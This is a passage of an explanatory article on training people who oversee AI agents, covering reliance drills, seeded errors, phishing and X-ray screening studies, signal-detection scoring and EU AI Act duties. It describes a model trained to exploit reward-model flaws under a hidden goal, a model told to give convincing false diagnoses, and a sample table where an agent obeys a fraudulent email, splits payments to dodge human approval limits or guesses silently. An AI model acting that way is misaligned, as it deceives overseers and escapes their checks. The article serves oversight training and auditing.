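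Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed the 17 developers in the summer of 2025, and 12 of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, so not watching was less risky. Longer tasks would give them more reason to watch, but also far more to read.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents already produce plans, actions and explanations faster than people can properly review them, and that people who have to approve one step after another stop paying attention. This is a position paper, not an experiment, but simple arithmetic supports the point about volume. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on an incident in July in which agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At ten seconds each, one person would need about 194 hours to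 read them, or almost five working weeks. Twenty people could finish in about ten hours, but each would see only a fraction of the material, and somebody would still have to connect the parts.

A better display might help. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built one for an agent that looks things up on the web. The usual display was a long record of each step. The new one added a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Twelve people used both displays to judge whether the agent's answers were right.

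Participants correctly rejected wrong answers faster with the new display, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. They also judged 77% of all answers correctly, compared with 73% before. But the published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the small gain came entirely from correct answers, of which they wrongly rejected two with the old display and none with the new one. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. This last result is uncertain with so few people, but worrying, because an overseer who feels sure has no reason to look again.

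One reason may be that the display repeated the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement, the list marked it as met. In an earlier study by the same researchers, people who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's approach had seemed reasonable, though a reasonable approach is weak evidence that the agent carried it out correctly.

### What engineers can change and what trainers can

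When there is too little time for a person to react, engineers can do more than trainers. Knight's account had a limit of $2 million, but nothing stopped the router when the account exceeded it. If the unwanted positions had built up evenly, they would have passed the limit in less than a second. No amount of practice could make a person react that quickly, but an automatic stop could have.

Where a person decides whether to stop, the decision depends on what a needless stop would cost. Let p be the chance that an anomaly is a real failure, L the loss that stopping a real failure would prevent, and C the cost of stopping a healthy system. On average, stopping is worthwhile if

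pL > (1 − p)C

If L is $100 million and C is $1 million, she should stop the system whenever the chance of a real failure is above about 1%. This takes little skill in interpretation, but it does require permission and a low response criterion, so it makes sense to train people to be suspicious. Such training makes much less sense when stopping is itself dangerous. A pilot can't switch off an aircraft in flight, and an agent that stops halfway through changing a database may leave it in a worse state than before. C may then be as large as L, so it matters a great deal whether the overseer can tell a real failure from an oddity.

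When causes are hidden, overseers need both better records and better training. A sensor on the valve at Three Mile Island could have made the light show the valve's true position, which no amount of practice could have done. But records help only if somebody can find the important entry, as Knight's 97 emails show. Trainers can teach people which record would distinguish two explanations, and slowing the system gives them time to look it up.

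Slowing, logging and stopping a system help much less when its failures look like success. The log will show that the code passed its check, and nobody stops a system that seems to be working. Training probably has most to offer here. People need to ask what they would see if the work were wrong, then devise a test that would reveal the error. AI users could practise this in a drill, although the second round of *Looks Fine to Me* is only weak evidence that people improve with experience.

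The remaining obstacle is that the system may change after the training. The Berlin students learned which function of their aid was unreliable. If an update then fixed the alarms but made the diagnoses worse, students who had practised with missed alarms would keep watching the gauges and trusting the diagnoses. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) point out in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that an agent with a lasting memory can also change without an update, because it may store something false or malicious in one session and rely on it in a later one. They offer a framework and do not estimate how often this happens.

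Engineers can record every version of an agent and every change to its memory, and hold back an update until the overseers have practised with it. Trainers can repeat the exercises, and they can also teach things that go out of date more slowly than an agent's typical mistakes, which may be different next month. One example is the rule that a refund must reduce what a customer owes. *Looks Fine to Me* gives some support for teaching this kind of knowledge. Seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and six beginners fixed 17%, though these groups are small, and people with more experience of AI agents did no better than the rest.

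## Practice exercises for people who oversee AI

A good AI system may make too few mistakes for people to practise catching them. Trainers can deliberately add known mistakes, called seeded errors, to the system's output to test or train the person checking it. Airports and large employers have used fake threats in this way for years, so there is some evidence on what the method can do.

### Reliance drills

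Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose planting errors in people's ordinary work in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*. In a reliance drill, an investigator secretly makes an AI assistant give bad advice and checks whether the user rejects it. To illustrate this, they used an exam question about a breathless woman with an unusual heart sound. The correct diagnosis was a hole between the upper chambers of the heart. They instructed GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, to give a false answer with a convincing explanation, and it answered that she had a narrowed heart valve.

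Suppose doctors use AI to draft emails to patients. The investigator first chooses an error that isn't obvious but is serious enough to affect a patient's health. She then assesses the risk of running the drill at work. She might have the software stop any email from going out during the drill, and let doctors suspend drills when a message is urgent. Then she plants the error, perhaps in one email in a thousand, and records whether the doctor catches it or tries to send the email. Afterwards she looks for any harm the drill has done and repairs it. She also debriefs the doctor so he doesn't conclude that the AI is useless. If he keeps failing, she might send him on a course, and if many doctors fail, the hospital might redesign the work or stop using the AI.

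Hunter and colleagues propose drills but don't test whether they work, and no trial of them appears to have been published since. In the trial they sketch, at least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 hard questions in an hour. Some would work alone, some with AI advice, and some with AI advice that included one or two planted errors, followed by feedback. Researchers would compare overall scores to see whether the drill had made students too distrustful. Counting how often students rejected good advice would measure this more directly.

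Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem one would have solved better alone, and failing a drill also doesn't prove that this happened. A student who has never learned about heart sounds would get a question about them wrong with or without the AI. A warning about AI won't help her, because she needs to learn some cardiology.

### Fake weapons in baggage X-rays

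Airport security officers look at thousands of X-ray images of bags that contain no weapon or bomb, and people often miss things they rarely find. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did.

Much of this comes from a change in the response criterion. Someone who almost never finds a weapon starts to want more evidence before she stops a bag. Suppose a screener's discrimination (d′) is 2. With a neutral criterion, she finds 84% of weapons and wrongly stops 16% of harmless bags. If her criterion rises to 1, she wrongly stops only 2% of harmless bags but finds only half the weapons, even though her discrimination has not changed.

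Many airports use threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real passenger's bag. Hofer and Schwaninger explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that the screener gets a message when she finds the added image, takes too long to find it, or raises an alarm on a bag without one.

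The false images make threats more common, which should lower her criterion again. They might also improve her discrimination by showing her what a dismantled bomb looks like. An airport that records only how many false images she finds can't tell which has happened. A guide by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, reports that short bursts of images spaced further apart work just as well as a steady supply. But CREST also warns that the images may not yet look real enough to make screeners feel that threats are common.

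When a screener stops a bag that has no false image in it, the machine can't determine whether the bag contains a real bomb, so somebody has to search it. Drills for AI overseers would raise the same problem. If a doctor rejects a draft with no seeded error, somebody has to check whether he was wrong or caught a real mistake.

### Fake phishing emails

Phishing emails trick people into clicking on a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff fake ones and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Hunter and colleagues see this training as a model for reliance drills, so how well the training works matters for those drills too.

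In 2025, Ho, Mirian and colleagues published *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, which describes an eight-month trial with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organisation. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* calls it the largest study of phishing training to date. The organisation randomly assigned employees to five groups and sent each person about one fake email a month. In four groups, people who clicked saw a training page. The page was either static or interactive, and either gave general advice or discussed the email they had just fallen for. In the control group, people who clicked saw only an error message.

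Training lowered the average failure rate by only 2%. The choice of email mattered far more: 1–2% of recipients fell for some emails, and more than 30% fell for others. An employer without a control group could send an email that was easier to spot in the second month and credit its training with the improvement. Anyone who runs reliance drills could make the same mistake by seeding an error that is easier to spot.

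The effect was small partly because few people received much training. Only people who clicked on a fake saw a lesson, and in a typical campaign about 10% of people clicked. More than half the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed fewer than a quarter. Those who completed interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click on a later fake, but people who finish a lesson may be more careful anyway.

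The trial measured clicks on fake emails but not how often people distrusted genuine ones, so it can't show whether training made people better at telling the two apart or just more suspicious of all emails. An earlier study by Lain and colleagues, described by Ho and colleagues, hints that much of the benefit comes from suspicion. In that study, trained staff did no better than staff who had only received an email warning them of the consequences of failing again.

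This result is discouraging for reliance drills that would show a short message to people who fail. It is weaker evidence about longer exercises in which everyone takes part and learns the answers.

### Teaching people where an AI fails

Seeded errors show overseers that an AI can be wrong, but overseers also need to know when to expect mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of how people respond to false answers from AI. It distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. General warnings that AI makes mistakes had weak and mixed effects. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising, though few studies had tested them.

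One way to teach overseers is through examples. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), people made predictions on selected cases, saw similar cases, and worked out for themselves when the AI could be trusted. The researchers used a simulated AI, so they knew the right answer. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues report in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) that only half the participants in the earlier study described the AI's strengths and weaknesses accurately. Those who did performed significantly better, though they may simply have been more able.

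Mozannar and colleagues used an algorithm to find groups of cases where people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model to describe each group. They taught these descriptions to people who had to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs. People and the AI were each right about 79% of the time alone. Together they were right 77.2% of the time without the lessons and 82.6% with them. With lessons based on another method of grouping cases, they were right 80.4% of the time, which is too close to 82.6% to show that the choice of groups mattered.

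The lessons made no difference when people answered exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. People scored 75.0% without the lessons and 74.4% with them. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) argues that these scores were the wrong measure, because someone may know that the AI is bad at a certain kind of question and still not have a better answer.

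Stringham and colleagues taught the same descriptions to 20 people and asked them, before and after, whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions. Eighteen people got better at predicting when it would fail, and the average gain was large (d = 0.88). But participants saw the same questions twice, and there was no untaught group, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about the questions again. Participants also got worse on four subjects. On questions about moral scenarios, their accuracy fell from 64% to 12%. The researchers think participants matched these questions to descriptions that didn't clearly apply.

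Their paper also gives trainers a way to choose which failures to teach. For any type of task,

coverage = the AI's errors on that type ÷ all its errors

error ratio = the AI's errors on that type ÷ its correct answers on that type

A type is worth teaching if both figures are high. With a minimum error ratio of 0.5, meaning that the AI is wrong at least one time in three, five types of school maths problem qualified for GPT-3.5 and together covered 37.6% of its errors. Only one type qualified for the stronger GPT-4o, and it covered 11.2%. Both models are old, and two are too few to show a trend. But if better systems have fewer obvious weak spots, listing them will help overseers less, and overseers will have to rely more on checks that work for any kind of task.

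### What people do after seeing an AI fail

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues had 577 Americans watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

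People who had seen the tool make one error bid an average of 27 cents for the chance to use it, compared with 24 cents after three errors and 21 cents after five. If they had expected it to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, that chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. Their bids fell as the number of errors rose, but by too little. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so some may have bid low because they doubted their own ability.

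Whether the tool had failed on simple or complex diagrams made no significant difference. The errors seem to have made people a little warier of the tool in general. In the Berlin experiments, by contrast, people learned which function of their aid was unreliable. This may have been easier because alarms and diagnoses are plainly different, and the students spent hours with the system.

People may also pay more attention when they know that a system is weak. Harvard D3, a research institute, describes a field experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and told them how good their AI was. Recruiters whose AI was right about 75% of the time outperformed those whose AI was right about 85% of the time, because they were less inclined to accept its choice automatically. This supports telling overseers how often a system fails. It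 is a poor reason to give them a worse system, since a drill might keep them alert with fewer drawbacks.

An overseer may also do better if she forms her own view before she sees the AI's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two most likely answers helped people a lot on the 46 questions the model got right, but didn't help meaningfully on the 76 it got wrong. People who answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers didn't show this pattern. But on the questions the model got right, they were 25 percentage points less accurate than people who saw its answers.

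### Models with planted faults

Researchers who audit AI models have built more difficult practice material. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue a goal it would not readily reveal. The model had learned about supposed flaws in the software that scores AI answers during training, and it tried to exploit them. One supposed flaw was that the software gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong.

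Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what its goal was. The three teams that could inspect its internal workings and training data all found the goal. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. This illustrates that practice can't make up for missing evidence, although four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access helped.

Such a model is good practice material because somebody knows what is wrong with it. A recipe with chocolate in it is also an ambiguous anomaly, since it might be a bad recipe or a clue to something much larger. But Marks and colleagues tested whether the teams could find the fault, and didn't measure whether the exercise made anyone better at auditing. To find out, they would have had to give the teams more models, including some with no planted fault.

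### An exercise for someone who supervises an agent

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads each invoice, compares it with the order and the delivery record, and prepares a payment. A supervisor can approve the payment or stop it. Trainers set up a copy of the system that can't move real money and prepare pairs of runs that look alike at first.

| What the supervisor sees | Real fault | Harmless explanation | Check that separates them |
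|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal payments to one supplier on the same day | The agent paid one invoice twice | The supplier made two identical deliveries | Compare invoice numbers and delivery records |
| A new bank account for a supplier | The agent obeyed a fraudulent instruction in an email | The supplier has changed banks | Look for a confirmation from a known contact |
| A run that takes three times as long as usual | The agent couldn't open the delivery record and guessed | The server was slow | See whether the record ever opened |
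| One invoice paid in two parts (used only in the test) | The agent split it to stay below the limit for human approval | The contract allows instalments | Read the contract |

During practice, the supervisor works through faults, harmless oddities and normal runs in a mixed order, without knowing how many of each there are. Before reading the agent's own summary of a run, she writes down what she thinks is happening and which check would prove her wrong, does that check, decides whether to stop the payment, and names the cause. Whether she was right or wrong, the trainer then tells her the true cause and asks what, if anything, misled her. This avoids the main weakness of phishing exercises, in which people who don't click learn nothing.

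The test uses 60 new runs, of which 20 contain faults, 20 contain harmless oddities and 20 are normal. The trainers count the faults the overseer stops (hits) separately from the oddities she stops (false alarms). *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used similar scoring. The study planted errors in three of five AI-assisted writing tasks and counted both missed errors and needless rejections, though it compared ways of making people stop and think, not training.

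The invented scores below show why both counts matter.

| Supervisor | Faults stopped (of 20) | Oddities stopped (of 20) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 10 | 6 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Afterwards, if she is only more suspicious | 16 | 13 | 0.46 | −0.61 |
| Afterwards, if she tells them apart better | 16 | 6 | 1.37 | −0.16 |

A trainer who counted only the faults would score both outcomes the same. Even the better result could be luck, because one person's rise in d′ is less than 1.5 times its standard error. The company should therefore combine the scores of many supervisors. It should also randomly assign some supervisors to spend the same time on ordinary training, and compare the two groups.

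Trainers should also record whether the trainee made the useful check and whether she named the right cause. If she makes the check more often but still names the wrong cause, she has learned where to look but not how to interpret what she finds. If she stops many normal runs, she has probably just become suspicious.

Five of the faults and five of the oddities in the test involve split payments, which she has never practised. If she improves only on the types she has practised, she has learned three particular checks. If she also improves on split payments, she may have learned to ask what evidence would distinguish between two explanations, which is closer to what Bainbridge hoped to teach.

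The trainers should test her again about three months later, without a refresher. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which people's gains from security training disappeared after one to five months. This test should use another unfamiliar fault, since split payments will no longer be new to her.

One-third of the test runs are faulty, far more than the trainee should expect at work. The trainers could add a long session with only two or three faulty runs. This would show whether she keeps looking when faults are rare, as an airport screener must.

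### When drills do harm

Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that drills could make people distrust good advice. An employee who feels her employer may trick her at any moment might also become anxious or turn to an AI tool that nobody monitors. Debriefing can help. Trainers should also give people credit for accepting sound work, because people who are rewarded only for rejecting work will learn to reject it even when it is sound.

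People may also learn to recognise the drill instead of the error. Hunter and colleagues' sample instruction asks the model for a very short explanation, so a doctor might learn to distrust short answers. Trainers can make this less likely by using real mistakes the system has made, and by making normal runs match the faulty ones in length and style.

How often errors appear also matters. If trainers plant an error in one email in a thousand, and the AI makes a serious mistake of its own in one in ten thousand, ten out of eleven errors a doctor sees will be planted. She might correct a real mistake but not report it because she assumes it was a drill. The software should therefore tell her whether an error was planted as soon as she reports it.

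Drills during live work can also cause the harm they are meant to prevent. A planted error may reach a patient if the software fails to stop it, and even an error the doctor catches takes time away from other patients. Hunter and colleagues accept that some settings, such as the command of nuclear weapons, are too dangerous for live drills. For agents that can move money or change records, it seems better to do most practice on a separate copy of the system. People will probably be more alert on the copy than at work, so the company could add a few live drills where it can easily undo a mistake.

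Exercises also become outdated when the system changes. After each update, trainers can run the old practice cases through the new system, remove those whose faults no longer occur, and add new cases from incident reports.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has special rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to keep the danger of automation bias in mind.

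Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support those people.

Neither article requires overseers to practise on failures. Article 26 requires training but doesn't specify what it should contain, how long it should last or how to test the result. An employer could use a drill as evidence that its overseers can detect and interpret anomalies, but could also try to meet the requirement with a lecture.

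Employers also have more time than the Act first gave them, which was until August 2026 for most of these duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

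Some employers will struggle to design good exercises even by then. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank on how a recruitment system built on another company's language model could comply with the Act. They warn that the model's supplier may not give the system's developer enough technical information, which would also make it harder for the employer to oversee the system. An employer in this position can still test the system on invented job applications with known right answers, but may have to find out for itself which mistakes its recruiters most need to practise on.
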